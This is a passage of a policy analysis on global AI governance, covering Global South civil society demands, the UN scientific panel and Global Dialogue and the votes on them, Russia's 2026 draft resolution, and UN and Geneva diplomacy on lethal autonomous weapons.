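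### Civil society at the Global Dialogue

Developing-country campaigners used much harsher language than the Group of 77 did at the Global Dialogue in July 2026. Two of their networks, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, said in a joint statement that AI innovation had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) reports that they blamed this on the "devalued, dehumanizing labor" behind AI training and the use of the South's minerals, land, energy and water.

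The campaigners wanted an end to "AI extractivism", a publicly run global computing facility for researchers from developing countries, and a binding treaty on corporate violations of human rights. The Group of 77 had asked for voluntary financing, but the campaigners invoked "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate negotiations that asks more of rich countries.

The statement also called for a worldwide halt to selling or using AI systems that seriously threaten human rights. Its examples were spyware, social scoring, autonomous weapons and software that identifies people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features. Many buyers of such systems are governments, including some in the Global South.

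The reported demands include nothing specific on engineered pathogens or loss of control, but they do include the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for full proof of harm before acting. The networks applied the principle to AI innovation in general. Applied to frontier models, it would support testing before release. People who call the present order neocolonial can evidently also want strict limits on AI.

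### Scholarly influence on UN speech

A citation would be the best evidence that this scholarship shaped what governments say, but speakers name none of these scholars in the reported passages of the speeches discussed so far. Shared wording is weaker evidence, and it counts only if a speaker is unlikely to have found the words elsewhere. Similar ideas alone prove very little, because people in a former colony can make the comparison with colonialism without reading this scholarship.

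The closest match in wording is in Kenya's AI strategy, which, according to Iluobe and Selvan, names data colonialism as a governance challenge. Such ideas could plausibly have reached Kenyan officials through KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network. *The Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (Birhane, 2019), an earlier magazine version of Birhane's argument, circulated on its mailing list in July 2019. This does not show that anyone who drafted the strategy read it. The term "data colonialism" also predates Couldry and Mejias's article, since Mohamed and colleagues trace it to work from 2016.

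The source of Mohamud's phrase "digital colonialism" is harder to trace. Its meaning, outsiders' control of African technology and data, is close to Birhane's, but Birhane herself cites a 2019 Al Jazeera article with the phrase in its title. By October 2026, the Chinese state newspaper Global Times was also using it to criticize Western countries. A speechwriter in Mogadishu could have taken the phrase from journalism, scholarship or Chinese state media.

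Algeria's foreign minister said that Africa must not be a "lab rat", an argument similar to Mohamed and colleagues' criticism of testing software on vulnerable populations. He could have made this argument without their paper, because France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian desert in the 1960s.

The joint civil society statement has more in common with the scholarship. Png had already discussed "digital extractivism", a term she took from the Ugandan research group Pollicy, and connected it with cheap digital labour and data extraction. Campaigners and scholars also know each other's work. For example, the campaign organisation ETC Group interviewed Birhane for its podcast *Algorithmic Colonisation with Abeba Birhane* (2020). "Neocolonial", however, has been common political language since Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first president, popularised the idea in the 1960s. The shared vocabulary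 suggests a common conversation but does not show who borrowed from whom.

Png, one of the main authors in this field, provides the most direct personal link to the UN. In *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) she wrote that she had led efforts there to put the interests of Global South stakeholders at the centre of policy on subjects including AI governance and autonomous weapons. This does not connect her with a particular speech, which a government's own staff would normally write.

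Governments have also influenced scholars. Mohamed and colleagues cited the refusal to sign the Osaka Track as evidence, and Png cited the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement as models for governing AI. Some of the resemblance between the papers and the speeches is probably due to scholars listening to diplomats.

### Objections to the colonial analogy

Colonial rule, unlike a lending app, involved conquest, forced labour and mass killing. Birhane accepts that the methods differ and bases her comparison on domination and profit. Data also differs from land, because a company can copy a person's records without taking them away, whereas a farmer who loses a field can no longer plant it. The person whose data is copied usually loses privacy, bargaining power or a share of the profit. These harms are serious, but calling them "colonialism" does little to show how serious they are in a given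 case.

Dividing the world into coloniser and colonised can also oversimplify. Mohamed and colleagues warn against reducing people's lives to "West and the rest". Birhane uses the Kenyan telecommunications company Safaricom to illustrate profits flowing abroad, but the Kenyan government owned 35 per cent of it. China fits neither role neatly. Png notes that observers describe its overseas digital investments both as neocolonialism and as an alternative to Western domination. In Global Network Initiative's *Mapping Faultlines*, panellists questioned the term "Global South" itself as a label that outsiders had imposed on very different countries.

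A more practical objection is that governments can use the analogy to protect their own surveillance or favoured companies. If the only problem is foreign control, a state can present its own control of data as liberation. Segun and colleagues report that Nigeria's government asked Twitter in 2022 for access that would let it delete posts it considered inappropriate or anti-government. They also describe activists' fears about police facial recognition in Uganda, and warn that foreign-made AI could help authoritarian governments suppress dissent. A local lender could ask for protection from Californian competitors and then collect the same data on the same terms.

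The scholars mostly anticipated this danger. Birhane criticises African authorities' use of facial recognition and warns that Kenya's biometric identity scheme could exclude minorities who lack the necessary documents. Png cautions against uncritical appeals to sovereignty and says that governments and citizens often want different things. She cites the same scheme, over which the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission sued the Kenyan government, alleging violations of privacy and equality.

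## Seats and votes on the UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The strongest numerical support for the representation objection comes from the UN's own advisers. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, examined seven prominent initiatives from outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of them, while Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were party to all seven.

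The advisers counted seven initiatives. Three were the 2019 AI principles of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), the G20's AI principles from the same year, and the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention. The other four were a ministerial declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. Because one of the seven was a G7 statement, no country outside the G7 could have joined them all, so the choice of initiatives partly determined the result.

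UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, has published a presentation of the findings. It shows that 118 countries had joined no initiative, 44 had joined one or two, and only 31 had joined three or more. Nine of the 118 were among the top 60 AI nations. The other 109 had little AI industry, which helps explain why nobody asked them to sign, though their citizens use AI and live with its risks.

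The advisers left out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one led by the United States and one by China. All 118 countries could take part in the Assembly resolutions. The sample also covered only initiatives that crossed regions, so an African Union strategy would not have counted. A country did not count as a participant merely because the European Union or the African Union had joined an initiative on its behalf. The figure therefore shows that most states had no part in the agreements that the leading economies organised among themselves and their guests, which is a narrower claim than critics sometimes make. Those states did have a vote on AI at the UN.

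### How the Assembly designed the two bodies

In September 2024, UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the details, and the rules for choosing the experts changed considerably between drafts. The first draft, of March 2025, had the Secretary-General appoint a 20-member expert committee alongside a second body of 40, according to Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In May the negotiators proposed a committee of 20 to appoint the 40 experts. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* reports that member states would have elected half of that committee and the Secretary-General picked the rest.

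The UN General Assembly's second revision included neither idea. Instead, the Secretary-General would recommend a list of 40 people and the Assembly would appoint them. This arrangement, which survived, lets states reject the list but gives them little control over the names. That protects the panel from a scramble for seats, but it also requires governments to trust the Secretary-General's choice.

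In June 2025 the campaign group Global Partners Digital raised serious concerns in *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) about whether the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue would be transparent, effective and based on human rights. The third revision of the UN General Assembly's draft then tightened several provisions. The Assembly adopted the final text as resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

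| Subject | Second revision | Third revision | Final resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | One of several selection criteria | Balance required; at most two members per nationality | Also at most two per affiliation; attention to candidates from countries at different levels of technology |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclosure encouraged | Disclosure required | Disclosure required |
| Capacity-building in the Dialogue | Two words, "capacity gaps" | Access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills | Same |
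| Open-source AI in the Dialogue | Absent | A listed topic | A listed topic |
| Follow-up | A chapter on AI in the review of the Compact | A separate Assembly resolution on AI governance | "Common understandings" on priority areas, as an input to the review |

The drafts don't show who proposed each change, but the additions on geography, computing and open source match what developing countries were asking for. The retreat from a separate resolution on AI governance looks like a concession to governments that did not want the UN to negotiate one.

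The panel's mandate is modest. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity and issue one summary report a year on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They could report evidence that a new model helps people design pathogens, for example, but could not recommend that governments forbid its release. India asked that the panel avoid prescribing policy, but the Assembly had already decided this. The co-chairs also meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views, which lets states with no citizen on the panel question it. One such session is recorded in UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

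Both bodies are confined to non-military AI. The third revision of the General Assembly's draft resolution excluded military uses only from the scope of the resolution itself. In the fourth revision, of July 2025, negotiators extended the exclusion to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. Autonomous weapons are clearly outside their remit. A terrorist's misuse of a commercial chatbot is probably inside it, as is a company's loss of control over its own system, so most of what people mean by frontier risk remains open to discussion. An army's use of a civilian model for cyberattacks would be much harder to classify.

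The Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The Assembly gave it seven topics, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI, capacity gaps, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. The meeting adopts no rules. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, write a summary. The resolution provides no new money for either body, so the secretariat must work within existing resources. Travel support for developing countries depends on voluntary contributions.

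The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. He warned other delegations not to think the group had given up its core priorities, especially capacity-building and meaningful participation. He didn't list the group's concessions, but they may have included the voluntary travel money and the softened follow-up.

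Denmark, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus and stressed the panel's scientific independence and the Dialogue's openness to participants other than governments. These priorities can conflict with the group's. Independence means a government cannot instruct even the experts it nominated. Openness to companies and campaigners brings in many people from countries that already have the most influence, because a technology company can send a delegation to Geneva more easily than a small ministry can.

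The United States let the resolution pass without demanding a vote. That same day, it demanded one on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a grouping of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1. It demanded a vote on AI only later, when the Assembly considered the people proposed for the scientific panel.

### The appointment vote of February 2026

On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the Secretary-General's list. The Assembly approved it 117 to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

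The United States lost the vote overwhelmingly, but the result did not quite represent the whole membership, because the other 72 member states did not vote. Delegations miss votes because they are short of staff or would rather not take sides, and a state that falls two years behind with its UN contributions can lose its vote. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to get below that limit.

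The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. She criticized the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel's members and said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, according to the Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

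The charge of overreach is weak because the panel is not allowed to prescribe policy. The complaint about transparency is stronger. Guterres said that the UN's digital office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, but governments then had to accept or reject all 40 names together. Britain, which welcomed the panel, asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and settle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

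Ukraine supported the creation of the panel but abstained from the vote on its list of members because it had serious reservations about one of them, the Russian nominee Andrei Neznamov. Neznamov is a specialist in AI regulation, and Ukraine objected to what it described as his close links to Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank. Its abstention shows that a vote on a whole list may reveal little about a government's view of AI.

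Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Two of the four countries that voted no or abstained, Paraguay and Tunisia, are members of the group. Argentina, whose president opposes regulation, either supported the list or did not take part in the vote. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran asked it to listen to developing countries. Neither asked it to study catastrophic risk, although the panel's mandate would cover that.

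### Who sits on the panel

Guterres described the members as "geographically diverse and gender-balanced", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The limit of two members per nationality most clearly affects the two leading AI powers. The United States and China have two members each, together a tenth of the seats, which is far below their share of the world's most capable models. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. Their selection satisfies the rule that one co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing country.

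The panel has 40 members, including two Americans and two Chinese. If each member counts for one country, at least 155 of the UN's 193 member states have no citizen on it. Having one would not give a government a vote, because members serve as individuals. The panel can improve the regional spread of expertise, but a government that wants to influence the rules for AI needs a seat elsewhere.

Leila Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington writes that the panel's members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. Most are AI specialists. The Associated Press lists the Americans as Vipin Kumar, a University of Minnesota professor who works on data mining and high-performance computing, and Martha Palmer, a retired University of Colorado linguist. The Chinese members are Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai,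 and Wang Jian, a cloud-computing expert at the Chinese Academy of Engineering. None of the four is described as working for a company that builds frontier models.

Academics can hold shares, consultancies or research grants from industry, so the shift from encouraging disclosure to requiring it mattered. Candidates had to declare financial, professional and personal interests when they were nominated, and members must keep their declarations up to date. The Assembly did not require the declarations to be published, although it did require publication of voluntary contributions towards travel. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to judge a complaint like Ukraine's.

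### What the Group of 77 wanted from the Dialogue

On 13 January 2026, after the bodies had been set up, the Group of 77 asked for a Dialogue with "a strong intergovernmental foundation", so that states' priorities would be central to its results. It wanted this principle to guide the format, the location and the choice of participants. The group's emphasis clearly differed from the European Union's, although it did not ask to keep companies or campaigners out.

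On 8 April the Group of 77 asked what progress there had been on travel support, eight months after the Assembly had encouraged donors to pay for it. It thanked the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, for avoiding simultaneous sessions, because many of its delegations are too small to attend two sessions at once. It also wanted more speaking time for ministers and more time with the panel's experts, and asked whether there would be interpreters and how delegations would register to speak. These practical details determine how much use a country with a four-person mission in Geneva can make of its formal right to attend.

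The group mostly asked to add development issues to the agenda. It wanted a clearer link to the Sustainable Development Goals, discussion of finance and the proposed Global Fund, and time for AI's effects on jobs, energy, water and critical minerals. It also wanted the Dialogue to consider how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to build AI. This is a Chinese complaint that the group had left out of its May and July statements, perhaps more because of the occasion or negotiations than a lack of interest.

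The April statement is useful evidence on the priority objection because the group was commenting on a concrete list of themes. It supported the list overall, and the list reflected every topic in resolution 79/325, including safe, secure and trustworthy AI. The group asked the co-chairs to add development, without asking them to drop safety or cut the time for it. With only two days available, additions would have left less time for the other themes, but if the group had thought safety was a distraction, it could easily have said so.

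### What came out of Geneva

More than 3,000 people attended the first Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. This was a real change from two years earlier, when the advisory body found that 118 states were outside the seven initiatives. At least about 90 of those states attended the Dialogue, even if all of the roughly 30 absent UN members were among the 118.

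The co-chairs took up the group's main theme, stressing that developing countries should gain the capacity to develop, shape and govern AI as well as access to it. They noted calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions. They also wrote about human rights, the protection of children and the participation of groups other than governments. CADE's account does not mention the Global Fund, environmental damage, coercive measures or loss of control, but it is a brief summary of a long document.

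A co-chairs' summary is not binding, so including a call for investment in computing power does not commit any government to pay for it, and the group had itself settled for voluntary finance. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, may matter more because its co-chairs must hold talks among governments to agree on common understandings of the priorities for AI governance. These understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when states may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

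### The Russian draft of November 2026

Before those talks, Russia proposed a draft resolution in support of the panel and the Dialogue. The Assembly's Second Committee approved it on 24 November 2026 by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), a Russian legal news agency report, says the draft was meant to sum up the two bodies' first year in an intergovernmental text and confirm states' support for them. The full Assembly was due to consider it in December.

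The number of abstentions is uncertain, though the difference does not affect the result. Russian reports, which rely on Russia's UN mission or the state news agency TASS, give 42. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which summarises a UN press release, gives 47. It reports the same number for a trade resolution approved at that meeting. The committee's trade text also drew 47 abstentions in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Second Committee Approves 15 Resolutions, Including on Achieving Gender Equality*, so EconoTimes may have used the trade figure for the AI vote by mistake.

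The draft has 13 paragraphs and excludes military uses. It affirms the UN's central role in discussions of AI and calls for technology transfer, stronger digital sovereignty, protection of cultural and linguistic diversity, and a narrower digital divide. *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026), in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, reports that the draft also stresses the importance of preventing a handful of companies and states from monopolising AI. According to *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026), on the Russian news site Nakanune, the draft says that states must respect human rights at every stage of work with the technology. None of these accounts mentions testing before release, a limit on frontier models or loss of control.

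Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for it. Mexico also voted for it but asked other states to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the two bodies. The United States, Britain, the European Union, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay opposed it.

On the Russian count, 79 of the 178 delegations that took part voted for the draft and 99 voted against or abstained, although Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said that most delegations did not believe the opponents' arguments, according to 72news.ru. Developing countries did not all support the draft either. Russia and Belarus are not in the Group of 77, so even if every other vote in favour came from the group, more than 50 of its 130-odd members did not support the text.

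One of these was Zambia. Russia's draft was about including developing countries, but Zambia abstained because the text secured no resources for poor countries to take part properly in the second Dialogue. The group had made the same complaint in April.

### Why the vote was so close

Western governments mostly gave procedural reasons. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said explicitly that its reasons were procedural. Ireland, for the European Union, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN digital process before substantive discussions had begun. Ireland was probably referring to the sequence in resolution 79/325, in which the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue lead talks on common understandings and the results go to the review of the Compact. A 2026 resolution that selected some themes from the first Dialogue would give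 those themes an advantage before the talks began.

Chumakov acknowledged that other states had accused Russia of creating parallel negotiations, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary and paying too much attention to open-source technology. He said Russia had removed the most troublesome passages and had not meant to split the consensus on AI. The United States still complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Its reported objection was not about the safety of open models.

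Chumakov's own explanation was that some states did not want to commit to helping developing countries or to express concern about the concentration of technology. The first claim is doubtful, because the same governments had accepted capacity-building in resolution 79/325 and in China's 2024 resolution. The second is more plausible, because China's resolution passed by consensus without the complaint about monopolies that Beijing had made in its 2023 initiative, and Russia restored a similar complaint. Some governments may well have disliked that language and preferred to talk about procedure.

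The sponsorship probably mattered too, since Russia was at war in Ukraine and North Korea was among the co-sponsors, although this reason does not appear in any of the reported statements. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because in August 2025 only the United States had voted against the text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, whose largest member is Russia, and 19 delegations had abstained.

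A year earlier, the Second Committee had passed a resolution on information and communications technologies for development, sponsored by one of its vice-chairs, by 174 votes to 2 with one abstention, according to the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the Second Committee* (2025). Western governments were evidently willing to vote for a text on technology and development when its sponsor was neutral. They also voted for the scientific panel in February 2026, nine months before opposing a resolution in support of it.

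| State or group | Creating the two bodies, August 2025 | Appointing the panel, February 2026 | Russian draft, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Let consensus pass | Against | Against |
| European Union | Welcomed the consensus | In favour | Against |
| China | Supported through the G77 statement | In favour | In favour |
| Paraguay | Let consensus pass | Against | Against |

The European Union's change from one vote to the next makes much more sense if the first was about an independent panel and the second about Russia's attempt to steer what followed than if both were about AI risk. The American votes are more consistent, but Washington's opposition to UN governance of AI could explain them as well as a belief that the dangers are small.

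The votes in favour are just as hard to interpret. India could support the draft because it wants technology transfer, Brazil because it distrusts large technology companies, and China because the text includes demands it has made since 2023. None of them had to take a position on limiting frontier models to vote yes. The Assembly's rules allow a delegation to request a separate vote on one paragraph. A separate vote on a paragraph about independent testing of the most capable systems, for example, would show far more about attitudes to catastrophic risk than the totals for the whole resolution.

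## Votes on autonomous weapons

Since 2023 most developing countries have voted for UN resolutions that are steps toward limits on lethal autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. A soldier uses such a weapon when sending out a drone to attack anyone its sensors identify as armed, but not when watching a drone's camera and deciding whom to hit. The user of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly whom it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Some of these weapons work without AI, but AI can make their behaviour harder to predict.

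The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue are not allowed to deal with military AI, so governments discuss autonomous weapons elsewhere. They have gone further there than on civilian AI, arguing over the text of possible prohibitions.

### Consensus in Geneva, majorities in New York

The main venue for talks on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The members could add a protocol on autonomous weapons, which would bind the states that ratified it. But all 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement (Jamaica Gleaner, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

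Talks in Geneva could produce binding rules, but the main military powers can block them. The General Assembly decides by majority vote, so other governments can outvote those powers there, although its resolutions are not binding.

Campaigners resent the consensus rule. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), one of the organisation's directors accuses some states of using the rule to block progress. The argument for consensus is that a ban achieves much less if the countries that make the weapons stay out of it. Supporters of the 1997 landmine ban accepted that limitation and negotiated outside the Convention, and China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined the landmine treaty. After the 2021 review conference failed, a campaigner predicted that countries such as Austria and New Zealand would also go outside the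 Convention to negotiate on autonomous weapons, according to HotNews.ro's *ONU a ratat șansa unui tratat privind ”roboții ucigași”*. In 2026 both countries were still pressing their case in Geneva.

The venue also affects who takes part. At least 65 UN members do not belong to the Convention, although they could join. The Assembly's 2024 resolution set up talks in New York that included all states for the first time, according to *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups. For the states outside the Convention, these talks partly answered the objection about representation.

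### The Assembly's resolutions

The Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each time after a vote in its First Committee. The committee approved another in October 2026. The totals below give votes in favour, against and abstaining, in that order.

| Year | Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 78/241 | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour |
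| 2024 | 79/62 | 161–3–13 | 166 in favour |
| 2025 | 80/57 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |
| 2026 | Draft | 163 in favour | Still to vote |

The full Assembly's figures for 2023 and 2024 come from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the 2026 figure from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Small changes between years mean little, because some delegations miss one vote and attend the next. In 2024, for example, five more states, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes in the full Assembly.

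The resolutions of 2023 to 2025 do not ban autonomous weapons. In the first, the Assembly expressed concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for war and the spread of these weapons to armed groups, and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. In 2025 it called on the Convention's members to finish the elements of a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The ICRC reports that in 2026 the 163 states called for negotiations on such an instrument.

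The next table shows how seven governments voted in the First Committee. The 2025 column comes from the country-by-country record in the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). For 2023, the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* lists only the states that voted no or abstained, so any other state either voted yes or was absent.

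| State | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Abstained | Abstained |
| India | Against | In favour |
| Pakistan | In favour or absent | In favour |
| Brazil | In favour or absent | In favour, as a sponsor |
| South Africa | In favour or absent | In favour |
| Russia | Against | Against |
| United States | In favour or absent | Against |

Among members of the Group of 77, only North Korea voted in committee against the UN General Assembly's draft *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and only Argentina, Burundi, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. Few UN texts on AI that went to a vote have had such broad support in the group. Brazil, Cuba, the Philippines, Sierra Leone and Sri Lanka, also members of the group, were among the draft's 21 sponsors.

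The UN library's catalogue entry for the adopted resolution, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), lists China and Russia as additional sponsors, although China abstained and Russia voted no. The sponsorship note cites the record of an earlier meeting, not the one at which the Assembly voted, so it probably belongs to another resolution.

According to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), delegations also requested separate votes on eleven paragraphs of the 2025 draft. These votes show hesitation that does not appear in the totals. India abstained on the first and third operative paragraphs but then voted for the whole text. China abstained on the first, third and fourth operative paragraphs, while India supported the fourth.

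### Regional calls for a treaty

Latin American and Caribbean governments had asked for binding rules before the Assembly first voted. Meeting in Belén, Costa Rica, in February 2023, they called for the urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, issued its own declaration in favour of a binding instrument that September. Members of ECOWAS, the West African regional bloc, made a similar call in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024, after the first vote.

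These were political statements, not draft treaties. The Belén communiqué stressed meaningful human control but left negotiators to settle which weapons to ban. The ICRC has been more specific. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A treaty based on this proposal would ban a drone that targets people by their body heat. It might allow a ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but limit where and for how long the crew could leave it on.

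A treaty of this kind would apply to countries that are behind in the technology as well as those ahead, so the regional groups were asking for a limit that would stop their own armed forces from acquiring some weapons later. This is hard to reconcile with a belief that technological limits serve only the countries already ahead.

### India's resistance and China's narrow ban

India has long doubted the need for a new treaty. HotNews.ro, citing Reuters, names it among the sceptics in 2021, alongside Russia and the United States. India voted for the 2025 resolution, which called only for further work towards negotiations, in a body where India can block the outcome. India therefore gave up very little by voting yes, so the vote is weak evidence that it has changed its mind.

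Shortly before the November 2026 conference, the advocacy group Lex International still counted India among the main opponents of negotiations, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. Press accounts written afterwards name the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents, but not India. India may have softened its position or let others object.

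India's caution more likely comes from military interest than from any complaint about gatekeeping. India has a large army and two nuclear-armed neighbours, so it has much more to lose from a ban than Costa Rica, which has no army. Pakistan faces a similar rivalry but voted for the 2025 text, in line with its demand at the Security Council for a ban on military uses of AI that lack meaningful human control.

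China says that it supports a ban, but its definition leaves very little to ban. In April 2018 it told the Convention's expert group that it favoured prohibiting the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not their development. In a position paper that year, China listed five features of the weapons it had in mind:

- They are lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in the task.
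- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, situations or targets.
- They learn from their surroundings and develop abilities beyond what people expected.

Critics reply that hardly any real weapon would meet all five criteria in China's definition. An army has little use for a weapon it cannot stop, so most designs would escape the ban on the third criterion alone. The ICRC's scheme would prohibit a drone that chooses and kills its own targets even if its operator could call it back, but a ban based on China's definition would not. Banning the most extreme cases could be a first step towards wider rules, but on its own it would barely restrict China, whose laboratories could continue their work.

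China called for human control in its 2023 AI initiative, but it has abstained in votes on autonomous weapons and has been less willing to support restrictions on them than most of the developing countries it claims to speak for.

### The review conference of November 2026

The Convention's members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. Until then, their expert group worked under a mandate to formulate "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). The mandate did not settle whether the instrument would be binding.

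By March, the draft under discussion proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and attack targets by themselves, according to ThePrint. The Dutch chair already predicted that governments would miss António Guterres's 2026 deadline for a binding agreement. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, its chair told a preparatory meeting (United Nations, 2026).

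Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries had agreed on a definition. The Convention has 128 member states, so the figure probably counts every member that did not object, including any that took no active part. Fewer states explicitly supported the next step. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them members of the Convention, that had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. The coalition had counted 42 the year before.

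Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The supporters included both European and Latin American governments, so the dispute did not split along North-South lines.

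Some delegations refused to accept the verb "negotiate", so the conference compromised on "develop", its Swiss president told reporters, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The Associated Press report in the Jamaica Gleaner translates the word as "elaborate". The expert group now has two years to write an instrument and recommend whether to make it a binding protocol.

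The conference postponed a commitment to negotiate binding rules on AI weapons, but the talks continue. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, urged governments to start work as early as the following Monday. The group has until 2028 to finish its work and could reach that deadline without agreeing on any binding rules. 72news.ru relays a Russian newspaper's misleading claim that the UN had put off discussion of regulating AI weapons until 2028.

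Nakamitsu called the result a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Both are fair. The Convention's members have agreed for the first time to write an instrument rather than only discuss its elements, but the states that blocked a stronger mandate in November can also block a treaty in 2028.

### Military AI and nuclear command

The Assembly adopted two other resolutions on military AI on 1 December 2025. Neither deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but their vote totals are easy to confuse with those above.

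The 2025 UN resolution on AI in the military domain passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It covers intelligence analysis, planning and other military uses as well as weapons. The Netherlands and South Korea introduced the original version in 2024, when delegates asked the Secretary-General to report on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons. The 2025 text called for informal exchanges among states in Geneva and set no limits on what armies may use. China voted for it in committee, where the UN record shows 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 5 abstentions. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) gives 166 votes in favour.

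The United States had voted for the 2024 version but opposed this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. According to Klare, it said the resolution risked leading to a global regime with "centralized control over a critical technology". American diplomats use the same argument against UN governance of civilian AI.

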